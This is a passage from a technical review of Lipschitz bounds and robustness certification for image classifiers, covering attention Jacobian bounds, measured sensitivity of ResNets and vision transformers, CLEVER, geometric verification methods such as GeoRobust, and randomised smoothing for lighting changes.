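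Even a reasonable bound for one layer becomes useless when multiplied through a network. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, improve the bound of Castin and colleagues by a constant factor, which lowers the 37,000 in the example to about 21,500. If normalisation contributes its maximum of 1,000, the bound for one attention step is about 21.5 million. Multiplying this across the 12 blocks of ViT-B/16 gives about 10⁸⁸, without counting the other half of each block. This calculation assumes a single head and unit weights, so it describes no actual network, but it shows that a finite constant can exist on bounded pictures while the bound on it is too large to be informative.

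### A bound that uses the attention map

The bounds above depend only on the weights and the lengths of the tokens. Yudin and colleagues also use the attention map P, the table of weights that the network computes for a particular picture. They prove that the Jacobian norm of one head is at most

‖V‖₂ · (‖P‖₂ + 2 · ‖X‖₂² · ‖A‖₂ · max_i m_i),

where X is the matrix of tokens and m_i is the norm of the softmax Jacobian for token i. They describe this as the first bound to show how the distribution of attention matters. *Lipschitz Normalization for Self-Attention Layers with Application to Graph Neural Networks* (2021) had already derived a bound with a term for how evenly the weights are spread, although it was not built around the softmax Jacobian.

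The new part is an accurate formula for m_i. If p₁ and p₂ are the two largest attention weights of token i, then

m_i ≤ p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂).

The value reaches its maximum, 0.5, when two weights are each 1/2. It is about 0.03 if one weight is 0.98 and the next is 0.01, and about 0.005 if all 196 weights are equal. By this measure, attention is most sensitive when a token draws equally on two patches, and least sensitive when it draws on one patch or on all of them equally. Because the bound takes the maximum over tokens, one token that splits its attention evenly between two patches can set the value for the whole head.

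Yudin and colleagues tested the formula on ViT-L with ImageNet images. It exceeded the true norm of the softmax Jacobian by 3.5% on average. An older formula, 2p₁(1 − p₁), exceeded it by 85%, and p₁ alone by about 2,000%. For the complete attention step, the new bound was also tighter than the earlier ones across all heads and layers of ViT-L, on 5,000 images.

It is not tighter for every input. In the example with 196 tokens, ‖X‖₂² is about 1,740 if the tokens point in unrelated directions, and the bound is then at most about 1,750. If all the tokens point in the same direction, ‖X‖₂² is 150,528, and the bound can exceed the 37,000 of Castin and colleagues. The bound is tighter on ViT-L because of the tokens and attention maps that real photographs produce.

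The bound also applies to the Jacobian norm at a single image, which power iteration can already estimate. To certify a radius, we would need the bound's largest value over the whole neighbourhood, where attention maps can differ from the one at the centre.

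## How large is the gap between measured local sensitivity and the global bounds?

The layer-product bound gives an upper limit on a network's Lipschitz constant, and slopes measured at real images give a lower limit. Khromov and Singh (2023) found in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* that these limits are about 40 orders of magnitude apart for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Most of the evidence puts typical behaviour near the lower end of that range.

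### Jacobian norms and image pairs

The most common measurement is the Jacobian norm, the steepest slope in any direction at an image. Researchers compute it for many images and report the largest value. This covers every direction, but only at the sampled images.

The other common measurement divides the distance between the outputs for two images by the distance between the images. If u is the direction from x to x′, as a vector of length 1, then

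‖F(x′) − F(x)‖₂ / ‖x′ − x‖₂ = ‖average of J(z)·u over the line from x to x′‖₂,

where J(z) is the Jacobian at the point z. The ratio is never larger than the greatest Jacobian norm on the line, and it is usually smaller for two reasons. The direction u is rarely the steepest one, and a rise in one part of the line can cancel a fall in another. In a small network that Khromov and Singh tracked, the largest Jacobian norm on the training set was 19.4 after 50,000 passes over the data, but the largest ratio between two training examples was only 8.8.

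Both measurements give only lower bounds, so they can prove that a Lipschitz constant is large but not that it is small.

### Forty orders of magnitude in ResNet-50

Khromov and Singh trained three ResNet-50s on ImageNet for 90 epochs. At 11 points during training, they computed the layer-product bound and the largest Jacobian norm on a fixed random sample of 200,000 training images. The layer-product bound was about 10²⁷ before training began.

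Measuring all 1.2 million training images at one of these points would have taken almost as much computation as training the network. To find out how much a sample misses, Khromov and Singh measured a smaller network, ResNet-18, on the full training set and drew random subsets from the results.

| Images in the subset | Largest Jacobian norm, on average | Shortfall from the full set |
|---|---|---|
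| 50,000 | 220.5 | 20.9% |
| 100,000 | 235.0 | 15.7% |
| 200,000 | 249.3 | 10.5% |
| 400,000 | 262.2 | 5.9% |

The maximum for the full set is therefore about 279. An error of 10% hardly matters when the gap is 10⁴⁰. But the estimate keeps rising as the sample grows, because a few unusual images determine the maximum, and it would probably rise further with images from outside ImageNet.

The lower bound also limits the radius that any certificate based on a global constant can guarantee. ResNet-18 takes normalised pixel values, so on the scale from 0 to 1 its constant is at least 279 × 4.4, or about 1,200. With a margin of 10, the formula r = M/(L√2) then gives a radius of at most 0.006. Brightening every pixel by one grey level moves the image about 250 times as far. Computing the global constant exactly would therefore not make this certificate useful for an ordinary ResNet-18. A local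 constant could still give a larger radius at images where the network is less steep.

### Is the largest measured slope close to the true maximum?

Khromov and Singh argue that it is, at least for inputs that resemble the data. They call the steepest slope across those inputs the effective Lipschitz constant.

Their clearest example has only two input values, so they could search the whole space. They drew 45 points from three overlapping groups and trained a small network until it classified every point correctly. They then computed three numbers:

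- The largest Jacobian norm at the 45 training points was 135.8.
- The largest at a million points covering the whole square was 144.2.
- The layer-product bound was 389.1.

The maximum sensitivity measured at the training points alone was within 6% of that found by the dense search, while the upper bound was 2.7 times too large. The network was steepest near its decision boundaries, which ran close to the training points because the groups overlapped.

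Nobody can search the space of ImageNet pictures in this way, so Khromov and Singh looked for larger Jacobian norms near the training images where ResNet-18's norms were largest. They averaged pairs of the top 1,000 such images pixel by pixel. The norms at the averaged images were higher than at ordinary training images, but by less than a factor of two. In another test, they perturbed CIFAR-10 images to increase the errors of six small CNNs. This changed the largest norm by no more than about 6% in either direction.

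These tests are good evidence that the slope does not become extremely large between photographs or close to them, but weaker evidence about its true maximum. An average of two photographs is still fairly smooth, and an attack that increases the error does not necessarily move towards inputs where the slope is larger. A more demanding test would change an image specifically to increase the Jacobian norm. Even a direct search for the maximum can fall well short of it, as Scaman and Virmaux's random search did in some networks with only two inputs.

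The measured maximum is a sensible summary of how a network behaves on photographs, and it is far more informative than a bound 10⁴⁰ times as large. But it is not enough for a certificate, which has to cover every input within its radius, including inputs that no camera would produce.

### CLEVER and Goodfellow's objection

CLEVER, introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), tries to estimate the steepest slope near an image, including at points that nobody has sampled. It works as follows:

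1. Choose a rival class j and a radius R. Draw random points within R of the image, and compute the length of the gradient of F_y − F_j at each one.
2. Do this in many batches and keep the largest length from each batch.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima. Its formula is G(z) = exp(−((a − z)/b)^c) for z below a, so a is the largest value it allows. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes how this endpoint serves as the estimate of the steepest slope.
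4. Divide the lead of y over j by a. The result estimates how far the image can move before j overtakes y.

The final score is the smallest result across all rival classes. The package described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) also caps the score at R, because the estimated slope may not hold farther from the image. CLEVER measures the slope of the lead directly, so it doesn't need the factor of √2 from the earlier formula.

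The method relies on a theorem from extreme value theory. The maximum of many independent random values, suitably rescaled, can approach only three types of distribution. Of these, only the reverse Weibull has a finite upper endpoint. In favourable cases, a moderate number of samples is enough to estimate that endpoint.

However, the theorem describes the limit of infinitely many samples. Suppose the steepest region fills one billionth of the ball around the image. Then 500,000 random points have a 99.95% chance of missing it, in which case the fitted curve does not reflect it. Steep regions can be very narrow, as the example of attention with tokens 0, a and −a showed.

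An attack that changes the label at distance 3 proves that the safe radius is at most 3, but a better attack might succeed at distance 1, so a security guarantee needs a lower bound on the distance. CLEVER was supposed to supply one. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and showed that CLEVER's score can be larger than the distance that fools the network.

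The cause is gradient masking, in which a network's gradients are uninformative although its output still changes. For example, a classifier might first round every pixel value to one of a few levels. Small changes between the rounding thresholds then have no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. CLEVER therefore estimates a slope of zero and returns its maximum score, R, even though pushing many pixels just past a threshold can still change the label.

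Later in 2018, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues) addressed masking by combining CLEVER with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The network still rounds the picture when it computes the scores, but the gradient calculation replaces the rounding step with a smooth function. The paper demonstrated this on a 121-layer CNN trained on ImageNet. CLEVER also avoids one common source of masking by using the scores instead of the softmax percentages, which barely change when a network is very confident.

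This deals with masking when the tester can identify and replace the step that causes it. It does not answer Goodfellow's more general objection, because the result is still an estimate from random samples. Weng and colleagues also derived a new guarantee for twice-differentiable classifiers, but they again estimated the quantity it requires using extreme value theory. CLEVER is therefore useful for comparing networks or finding weak ones, but a high score does not certify that a network is robust.

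### Why AlexNet seems both steep and flat

Measurements of the same network can differ greatly even when all of them are correct. Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, obtained these three values for AlexNet:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Upper bound from the layers | 2,510 |
| Largest local constant at 500 ImageNet images | 1.44 |
| Largest ratio among a million random image pairs | 0.00732 |

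The output here is the features after the last of the five convolutional layers, not the class scores. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and on a scale from 0 to 1 all three results would be 255 times as large. So they can't be compared with the figures for ResNet-18, though they can be compared with one another.

The upper bound is about 1,700 times the largest local constant. Zou and colleagues also put the gap between the local constant and the pair ratio at about three orders of magnitude, but their figures for the two differ by a factor of about 200.

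The local constant describes a tiny step in the worst direction, whereas two random photographs are far apart and differ in some other direction. The model's output can rise and fall steeply between them and still end up at nearly the same value. When Zou and colleagues moved an image along its steepest direction, the ratio of output change to input change approached the local constant only for very small steps and was much lower for large ones.

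Even if the slope never changes, how much a step changes the output depends on its direction. A random step typically changes a single score only as much as a worst-case step hundreds of times shorter. Direction may affect AlexNet's pair ratios less, because AlexNet has many output features and photographs do not differ in random directions.

The ReLUs also reduce the differences between photographs. When Zou and colleagues replaced them with the identity function, AlexNet's largest pair ratio rose about twelvefold. For GoogLeNet, a deeper CNN, it rose from 0.048 to 1,100.

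The local constant still matters when the pair ratio is small. Zou and colleagues moved each of 50 images along its steepest direction until AlexNet's classification changed. The distance needed was of the order of 1,000, or about 4 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and the label for one image of a king snake changed to "loggerhead turtle". Steps of similar length in random directions were mostly less effective. The steepest direction at an image therefore remains harmful well beyond the small region where its slope is greatest.

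### Slopes grow during training, but not steadily with network size

In a small fully connected network, Khromov and Singh found that training multiplied the largest Jacobian norm by 63 and the layer-product bound by 66. In a version 256 times as wide, the factors were 40 and 10. In ResNet-50, the fitted trends imply that the layer-product bound grew about 19-fold from epoch 60 to epoch 90, while the largest measured norm grew by only 22%. The bound is therefore a poor guide even to how fast sensitivity grows in a deep network.

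A network's robustness depends on the ratio of its margin to its slope. The usual training objective rewards ever larger margins, so a steeper network is not necessarily easier to fool.

As networks get larger, their local sensitivity can rise and then fall. Khromov and Singh trained CNNs of increasing width on CIFAR-10, and in one set of runs the largest Jacobian norm was 148 for the narrowest network, 756 for one twice as wide, and 106 for one eight times as wide. The peak came near the size at which a network has about as many parameters as there are training images. Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, found a similar rise and fall in CNNs and vision transformers, peaking where the networks became just large enough to fit all the training labels. They averaged the squared Jacobian norms instead of taking the largest,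 so their result describes typical images rather than the worst ones.

One explanation is that a network with barely enough capacity to fit every training example, including mislabelled ones, has to learn a function that changes sharply, while a larger network can fit the same examples with a smoother one.

### Are vision transformers smoother than CNNs?

Khromov and Singh also measured a vision transformer during training on ImageNet, using 50,000 images and a single training run. Attention has no global Lipschitz constant on an unbounded space, so they gave only lower bounds. They plotted these beside the values for ResNet-50 on the same images. This comparison cannot show which network is more robust, because the networks' output scores may be on different scales and the sample may miss the images where those scores change fastest.

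Chen (2024), in *Is Smoothness the Key to Robustness?*, argues that attention makes networks smoother and therefore more robust. As part of the argument, Chen estimates theoretical Lipschitz bounds of about 0.74 for attention and about 15 for convolution, for layers with random weights and typical sizes. These are upper bounds and omit constant factors, so the layer with the smaller bound is not necessarily smoother.

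The other part is an experiment on CIFAR-10 with a measure called TopoLip. A layer's outputs for all the test images form a cloud of points, and a diagram summarises the cloud's clusters and holes. The distance between the diagrams before and after a layer measures how much that layer rearranges the cloud. TopoLip is the largest relative change in this distance from one layer to the next, and Chen interprets a low value as smoothness.

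| Network | TopoLip | Clean accuracy | Points lost to Gaussian noise | Points lost to snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, small | 0.97 | 77.8% | 24.4 | 22.5 |
| ViT, base | 1.15 | 85.2% | 24.4 | 9.4 |
| ViT, large | 0.82 | 87.0% | 45.6 | 50.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.29 | 90.9% | 40.9 | 17.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.45 | 91.4% | 41.4 | 18.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 1.50 | 91.8% | 39.9 | 16.8 |

All three transformers had lower TopoLip values than the ResNets, and the two smaller ones lost much less accuracy under noise. But the large transformer, the smoothest of the six by this measure, lost more accuracy than every ResNet on four of the five corruptions tested. With a second version of the measure, ResNet-50 was slightly smoother than the base transformer. TopoLip therefore did not reliably predict the loss of accuracy here. It also doesn't bound the Lipschitz constant, because it doesn't measure how fast scores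 change with pixels.

In *Vision Transformer Finetuning Benefits from Non-Smooth Components*, Odonnat, Chapel and colleagues (2026) fed pairs of different images into pretrained transformers and computed the average ratio of output change to input change for each component. The ratio was below 1 for layer normalisation but above 1 for the attention modules and the feedforward layers (the small networks that process each token separately), so these two amplified the differences between images on average. The components ranked in the same order in transformers with 86 million and 632 million parameters. Attention amplified differences more in the larger one, which divides the picture into more patches.

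Layer normalisation shows how far typical behaviour can be from the worst case. In theory, one normalisation step can multiply a tiny difference by 1,000, but in these networks it reduced the difference between two images on average. Multiplying the averages for individual components does not give the slope of the whole network, because each component receives different inputs and the residual connections add its output to the original signal.

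Odonnat and colleagues also found that steepness can help fine-tuning. In more than 1,000 runs, they trained one type of component at a time and froze the rest of the network. Average accuracy over 11 datasets was 90.8% when they trained the attention modules and 89.8% when they trained the normalisation layers before attention. The difference is small, but it suggests that forcing every component to be smooth could make a transformer harder to adapt to new data.

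### Why lighting and rotation rarely follow the steepest direction

For a small step in direction u, the slope of the scores is ‖Ju‖₂. The Jacobian J has a set of perpendicular directions v_i, each of which it stretches by a factor σ_i, and

‖Ju‖₂² = Σ σ_i² (v_i · u)².

The slope equals the Jacobian norm only if u points along the direction with the largest σ_i. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 scores, so at most 1,000 of the σ_i are above zero, while the image has 150,528 dimensions. On average, at most 0.66% of a random direction's squared length lies in directions that affect the scores. Its slope is therefore typically no more than about 8% of the steepest slope, and usually less because the σ_i are unequal.

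Lighting and rotation don't move a picture in random directions, but they probably miss the steepest direction too. Uniform brightening moves every picture in the same direction, whereas Zou and colleagues infer from their AlexNet measurements that the steepest direction varies considerably between images. If so, brightening can't be the steepest direction for all of them. Brightening also adds no fine detail. When Yin and colleagues added wave patterns of equal norm to images, a uniform shift did little harm to ResNet-50, while many finer patterns did a great deal.

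A small rotation changes each pixel in proportion to its distance from the centre and to how quickly the brightness varies along its path. The change therefore follows the edges in the picture, while the direction in which the network's output changes fastest also depends on its weights. Training probably helps to keep these directions different, because photographs vary in exposure and are often slightly tilted, and a network whose output changed sharply with either would make many errors on its training set. The training set contains few examples of the fine patterns that attacks use, so ordinary training does little to reduce the slope in those directions.

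Gruver and colleagues measured the slope for rotation directly by computing the Lie derivative, which gives the slope of the scores at 0°. However, they averaged its square over many pictures and did not look for the picture with the steepest slope.

The ResNet-18 figures roughly show how much a global constant overstates the effect of lighting. A constant of 1,200 would allow a brightening of one grey level to change the margin by about 2,600. Yet Mehrbod and colleagues found that brightening images by about 76 grey levels lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by only 6 or 7 points. The networks differ, and the constant comes from ResNet-18's steepest known image. But if brightening had an effect close to that limit on typical pictures, it would change nearly every label.

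## Is it safe to assume that the output varies smoothly with an angle or a brightness setting?

A classifier tested at every whole degree could still change its answer between two of those angles if its margin changes fast enough. The rate at which the margin changes per degree, or per unit of brightness, is the parameter slope. For most rotations and lighting changes this slope is finite, because neither the pixels nor the scores can change infinitely fast, but researchers rarely know how large it is. Estimating it from test results gives no guarantee, and the methods that offer a guarantee either handle only small networks or replace the classifier's answer with a vote over many altered copies of the picture.

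### From parameter to pixels to scores

Let T_t(x) be the picture x after a rotation by t degrees or a brightening by t, and let m(t) be the classifier's margin on it. The parameter sets the pixel values, and the pixel values set the scores, so the chain rule gives

m′(t) = g · v.

Here v lists how fast each pixel value changes with t, and g is the gradient of the margin with respect to the pixel values.

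Limits on v need only the picture and the transformation. For uniform brightening, every entry of v is 1. For rotation, each new pixel takes its value from a position in the original picture that usually lies between grid points. Bilinear interpolation blends the four pixels around that position. If the upper two have values a and b, the lower two have values c and d, and the position is a fraction p of the way across and q of the way down, the result is

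(1 − q) · [(1 − p)a + pb] + q · [(1 − p)c + pd].

As the position moves right, this value changes at the rate (1 − q)(b − a) + q(d − c), a weighted average of two differences between neighbouring pixels. This rate never exceeds 1 per pixel of movement. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses this bound to prove that rotation, shift and scaling with bilinear interpolation are Lipschitz in their parameters.

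A point d pixels from the centre moves πd/180 pixels per degree of rotation. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the middle of an edge is about 112 pixels from the centre, so it moves 1.95 pixels per degree. At 0° it moves along the edge, so the pixel value there changes by at most 1.95 per degree. If neighbouring pixels in that area differ by no more than 0.1, the limit falls to about 0.2.

A pixel's value changes without jumps, but its slope changes abruptly when the pixel's source position crosses a grid line. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) prove in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* that the steepest slope between these kinks is a valid Lipschitz constant.

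The gradient g is hard to bound because it depends on the network. A global constant L and the speed K of the picture together limit the parameter slope to √2 · L · K, but this limit is very large for an ordinary network. Suppose pixel values change by 0.05 per pixel of movement. A typical pixel lies 91 pixels from the centre and moves 1.6 pixels per degree, so its value changes by 0.08 per degree, and all 150,528 values together give K ≈ 31. The global constant of the ResNet-18 that Khromov and Singh measured is at least 1,200. Even if it were exactly 1,200, the limit on the parameter slope would be about 53,000 per degree, while the margins in this report's examples are 10 or less.

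### Transformations that make pixels jump

Some image operations have no finite slope even at the pixel stage.

**Nearest-neighbour sampling** copies the closest original pixel, so pixel values jump at certain angles and have no Lipschitz constant. However, a limited range of angles produces only finitely many different pictures, so a program can in principle test them all. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) describes an earlier verification method that does this and notes that it becomes infeasible with bilinear interpolation.

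**Rounding to 8 bits** also causes jumps of one grey level, so no rotated picture stored in an ordinary file is strictly Lipschitz in the angle. But rounding changes each value by at most half a grey level, which moves a 224-by-224 picture by at most 0.76. A proof can treat the picture as smooth and add an allowance for this error, as Fischer and colleagues do.

**Padding** fills the areas that rotation leaves empty, and a pixel can change suddenly when padding replaces picture content. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by blacking out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the picture. Rotation never brings padding into that circle.

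**Changes of perspective** can send the source position to infinity. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, study pictures of flat surfaces, such as road signs, taken by a camera that moves or turns. If a camera with focal length f (in pixels) turns sideways by an angle ψ, a pixel whose horizontal distance from the centre is w takes its value from the horizontal position

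f · (f sin ψ + w cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − w sin ψ),

also measured from the centre. The denominator is zero when tan ψ = f/w. With f = 200 and w = 100, this happens at 63.4°. The source position moves at 4.4 pixels per degree when ψ is 0°, but at about 970 pixels per degree when ψ is 60°.

With black padding, the pixel has already turned black by then, so its value stays constant even though the position formula gives an infinite bound. If the padding instead reflects or repeats the picture, the pixel would flicker faster and faster. In the tests by Durand and colleagues, the critical angles were between 72° and 90°, far outside the range of camera movements they wanted to verify.

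### How close together must the tested angles be?

If tests h degrees apart find a smallest margin of m, and the margin never changes by more than S per degree, it is at least m − S · h/2 at every angle in between. The label is therefore safe over the whole range if

h < 2m/S.

If the smallest margin is 0.8 and the slope is at most 0.5 per degree, any spacing under 3.2° is enough. If the true slope can reach 2 per degree, the spacing must be under 0.8°.

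Underestimating S therefore has serious consequences, and tests tend to underestimate it. For example, a margin could be 0.8 at 0°, fall steadily to −2.2 at 1.5° and climb steadily back to 0.8 at 3°. Its slope would have a magnitude of 2 per degree throughout. Testing only at 0° and 3° would give the same margin twice, which suggests a slope of zero, and would miss the wrong answers in between. The largest slope found in a set of tests is only a lower bound on S, but the proof needs an upper bound. Such dips are plausible, since Engstrom and colleagues found in a grid search that the angles that fool a network are often scattered.

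The crude limit of 53,000 per degree would be safe if L were 1,200, but it would require testing angles 0.00003° apart. Covering rotations of up to 30° in both directions would take about two million runs of the network for one photograph.

### GeoRobust and the missing constant

GeoRobust, a program by Wang and colleagues, searches for the combination of rotation, shift and scaling that gives the lowest margin. It builds on DIRECT, a 1993 algorithm that, unlike classic Lipschitz optimisation, can choose where to search without being given the slope limit in advance.

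1. The program treats the allowed parameter values as a box and computes the margin at its centre, which is the unaltered picture.
2. It divides the box into thirds and computes the margin at the new centres. For rotations of up to 20° in either direction, these are −13.3° and 13.3°. With several parameters, it divides along each of the longest sides, and the lowest margins end up in the largest new boxes.
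3. It selects the most promising boxes, divides them in the same way and repeats.

The third step would normally use the constant. If the slope limit is S, a box with margin m at its centre and half-width r could contain a margin as low as m − S · r. Suppose one box has a margin of 3 and a half-width of 1/2, and another has a margin of 1 and a half-width of 1/6. The large box could contain the lower margin if S is above 6, and the small one if S is below 6. Instead of fixing S, DIRECT divides every box that would be the most promising for some positive value of S. This combines a local search around low margins with a global search of large unexplored boxes. GeoRobust also divides some of the next most promising boxes, because a graphics processor can evaluate many pictures at once.

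Every round divides at least one of the largest remaining boxes, so the boxes all shrink eventually. If the margin is continuous, the search therefore comes as close as desired to the true minimum, given enough rounds. No one needs to know S for this to be true, but without S no one can tell when the search has gone far enough. Wang and colleagues prove that after T rounds with n parameters, the lowest margin found is within

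S · (T + 1)^(−1/n)

of the true minimum, where S is the slope over the whole width of the box. A slope of 2 per degree over a 40° range makes S at least 80. Their ImageNet benchmark used four parameters and at most 150 rounds, for which the formula guarantees only that the result is within about 23 of the minimum. That is far too loose to certify a typical margin.

The "verified" results therefore come from a different calculation. GeoRobust takes the steepest slope between any two points it has compared, multiplies it by half the sum of the side lengths of the box with the lowest margin, and subtracts the product from that margin. If the result is positive, the picture counts as verified. This is valid only if the recorded slope is at least as large as the true slope in that box and the box contains the true minimum, and neither condition is guaranteed. Wang and colleagues also assume that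 the network is Lipschitz and rely on earlier work for the proof. This assumption is the least worrying, because pixel values are bounded, and both CNNs and standard vision transformers have finite Lipschitz constants on bounded inputs.

The benchmark tested 18 ImageNet classifiers on images rotated by up to 20°, shifted by up to 22.4 pixels and scaled by up to 10%. The third column gives accuracy under the worst transformation the search found.

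| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Worst case found | "Verified" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 64.4% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 78.4% | 54.0% | 31.1% |
| ResNet-50, widened | 81.6% | 49.4% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 80.0% | 54.2% | 48.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.4% | 53.8% | 46.2% |
| ViT, 32-pixel patches | 75.6% | 23.4% | 19.0% |
| ViT, 16-pixel patches | 81.4% | 41.2% | 34.2% |
| Large ViT, 16-pixel patches | 83.4% | 49.2% | 40.2% |
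| BEiT (transformer) | 83.8% | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Large BEiT | 85.6% | 65.6% | 58.2% |
| Swin (transformer) | 80.2% | 34.6% | 13.2% |

The third column is more trustworthy. Each failure in it is an actual transformed picture that the network misclassified, so the true worst-case accuracy cannot be higher than the figure shown. The last two columns differ by 23 points for ResNet-50 and 21 for Swin. This difference is the share of pictures for which the search found no failure but the estimated bound was not positive.

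Wang and colleagues conclude that networks with more parameters are more robust, and that extra depth helps more than extra width. The trend in size has clear exceptions. For example, ResNet-50 did better in the third column than the large ViT, which has more than ten times as many parameters. The evidence about depth is mixed, since going from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 raised the worst-case accuracy by only 0.2 points, and ResNet-152 did no better. The networks also differ in training, so the benchmark can't isolate the effect of size or depth.

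GeoRobust is an efficient search method. On another ResNet-50 with the same set of transformations, it gave 46% after about 1,300 network runs per picture, taking 4.5 seconds. A grid search with 100,000 runs also gave 46% but took 251 seconds. On CIFAR-10 with rotation alone, both methods gave 74.8% for rotations of up to 10°. The agreement suggests that the estimated slopes were usually adequate, particularly with one parameter, but a grid can also miss a narrow dip.

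### Proofs that bound the pixels first

Batten and colleagues apply Lipschitz optimisation only to the pixel values, whose Lipschitz constants they can compute. They use a verifier for the network, a program that proves statements about every input in a given set, so they don't have to estimate the network's slope.

For each pixel, they look for simple limits that hold at every angle. The easiest is a fixed range, such as "between 0.1 and 0.8", but even a small rotation can make such ranges wide. A sloping line above and another below follow the pixel's curve more closely, and two joined line segments on each side do better still. To construct a lower limit:

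1. Compute the pixel's value at a sample of angles.
2. Fit line segments that lie as close as possible to these values without rising above any of them.
3. Bound how far the segments could rise above the true curve between the sampled angles.
4. Lower the segments by that amount.

The third step uses the pixel's Lipschitz constant. If the error is e₁ at one end of an interval of length h and e₂ at the other, and it changes by at most S per degree, it cannot exceed (e₁ + e₂)/2 + S · h/2 anywhere between them. With both errors at zero, S = 0.4 and h = 0.5°, the limit is 0.1. Halving the interval reduces the second term to 0.05, and the program keeps splitting until the limit is tight enough. A tester would use the same formula for the margin, but here S is a true upper bound.

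The verifier then checks every picture whose pixels all stay within their upper and lower limits. These include pictures that no rotation can produce, because each pixel can vary independently of the others. A network may therefore fail the check even though no real rotation changes its label. But if it passes, its label provably stays the same over the whole range of angles.

The networks are tiny by ImageNet standards. The pictures are from MNIST except in the last row.

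| Network | Change | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 512 ReLU units in total | Rotation, 5° | 28% |
| 6 layers, 1,536 ReLU units in total | Rotation, 15° | 2% |
| CNN with 2 layers | Rotation, 10° | 48% |
| CNN with 3 layers | Rotation, 30°, in ten parts | 92.9% |
| CNN with 3 layers, CIFAR-10 | Rotation, 2°, with 2% shear, in four parts | 66.0% |

The verified share for the CNN in the third row was only 20% with single straight lines, so the tighter pixel limits more than doubled it. For the remaining 52% of the pictures, the verifier found neither a proof nor a counterexample within 30 minutes. Splitting the range helps because a pixel's curve is almost straight over 3°, but the program then has to compute the limits and run the verifier for each part. The two best results are close to the networks' clean accuracies of 99.1% and 68.5%.

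Durand and colleagues extended this method to camera movement and applied it to networks from a competition for verification programs. When the camera turned sideways by up to 5°, they verified 25% of the MNIST pictures, 7% of the CIFAR-10 pictures and none of the traffic signs. When it rolled by up to 5°, which is equivalent to rotating the picture, the shares were 61%, 69% and zero. Because 178 of the traffic-sign checks ran out of time, the zeros don't mean that every sign network fails in practice. On MNIST, widening the range of sideways turns from up to 1° to up to 10° reduced the verified share from 76% to zero.

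Their most practical test used a classifier for pilots that detects whether a runway is visible. They could certify only 16% of the test pictures for camera shifts of 10 cm, and 1% for rotations of 1°. The network wasn't trained for robustness, and the low figures may reflect loose bounds in the certification method as well as real weaknesses in the network.

### Making the output smooth by averaging

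Randomised smoothing changes the classifier so that its output must vary smoothly. The program makes many copies of the picture, alters each by a random amount, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. The original method adds Gaussian noise to every pixel. Li and colleagues, and Fischer and colleagues, also randomise the transformation parameter.

Suppose the program brightens each copy by a random amount β from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let p(t) be the share of copies labelled "pelican" when the program first brightens the original picture by t. Brightening by t and then by β is the same as brightening once by t + β, so p(t) is an average of the classifier's answers over brightness settings centred on t. Increasing t slightly only moves the centre of that average.

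The share changes fastest if the classifier says "pelican" at every setting above some threshold and never below it. Then p(t) follows the cumulative normal curve, whose steepest slope is

1/(σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.4/σ.

This limit holds whichever classifier is smoothed. Even if the network's own output changes very steeply or jumps, the share of votes is still Lipschitz in the brightness setting, with a known constant. Korzh, Pautov and colleagues (2023) base the method in *General Lipschitz* on this view of smoothing.

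For Gaussian randomness, the exact shape of the curve gives a better guarantee than the slope limit alone. If the winning class has a share of at least p_A and every other class has a share of at most p_B, the smoothed answer stays the same for all changes of t up to

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative standard normal curve. With σ = 0.3, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.38. The slope limit alone would give 0.30. Certifying brightness shifts of up to 0.4 requires a winning share of about 91%.

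This radius is measured in brightness rather than pixel distance, so the certificate doesn't have to cover every other change that alters the pixels by the same amount.

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the network inside it, and it is statistical because the program estimates the shares from a finite number of copies. For lighting changes, Li and colleagues used 100,000 copies per picture and accepted a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. The proof also requires that two alterations in a row have the same effect as a single one. Clipping breaks this rule, since brightening a value of 0.9 by 0.3, clipping it at 1 and then darkening it by 0.3 gives 0.7 instead of 0.9. Li and colleagues certify a brightness formula without clipping, so their proof covers an idealised version of what happens in an 8-bit file.

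Contrast and gamma changes fit the same scheme, except that their parameters multiply when combined. Multiplying pixel values by 1.5 and then by 1.2 is the same as multiplying them by 1.8, and raising them to the power 1.5 and then 1.2 is the same as raising them to the power 1.8. Korzh and colleagues derive guarantees for such changes and for combinations of them. The bound has an exact formula in simple cases, but in complicated ones they compute it numerically from random samples, and an error in that calculation would weaken the guarantee.

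For ordinary lighting changes, three methods make the smoothness assumption true over a useful range. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Korzh and colleagues certified 69% of pictures for brightness shifts of up to 0.4, 68% for contrast factors from 0.6 to 1.4, and 66% for gamma from 1 to 2. In the same comparison, the method of Li and colleagues reached 68% for brightness. GSmooth, a 2022 smoothing method that trains a second network to imitate the transformation, reached 67% for both brightness and contrast. Differences of a point or two matter little.

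### Why rotation is harder to certify

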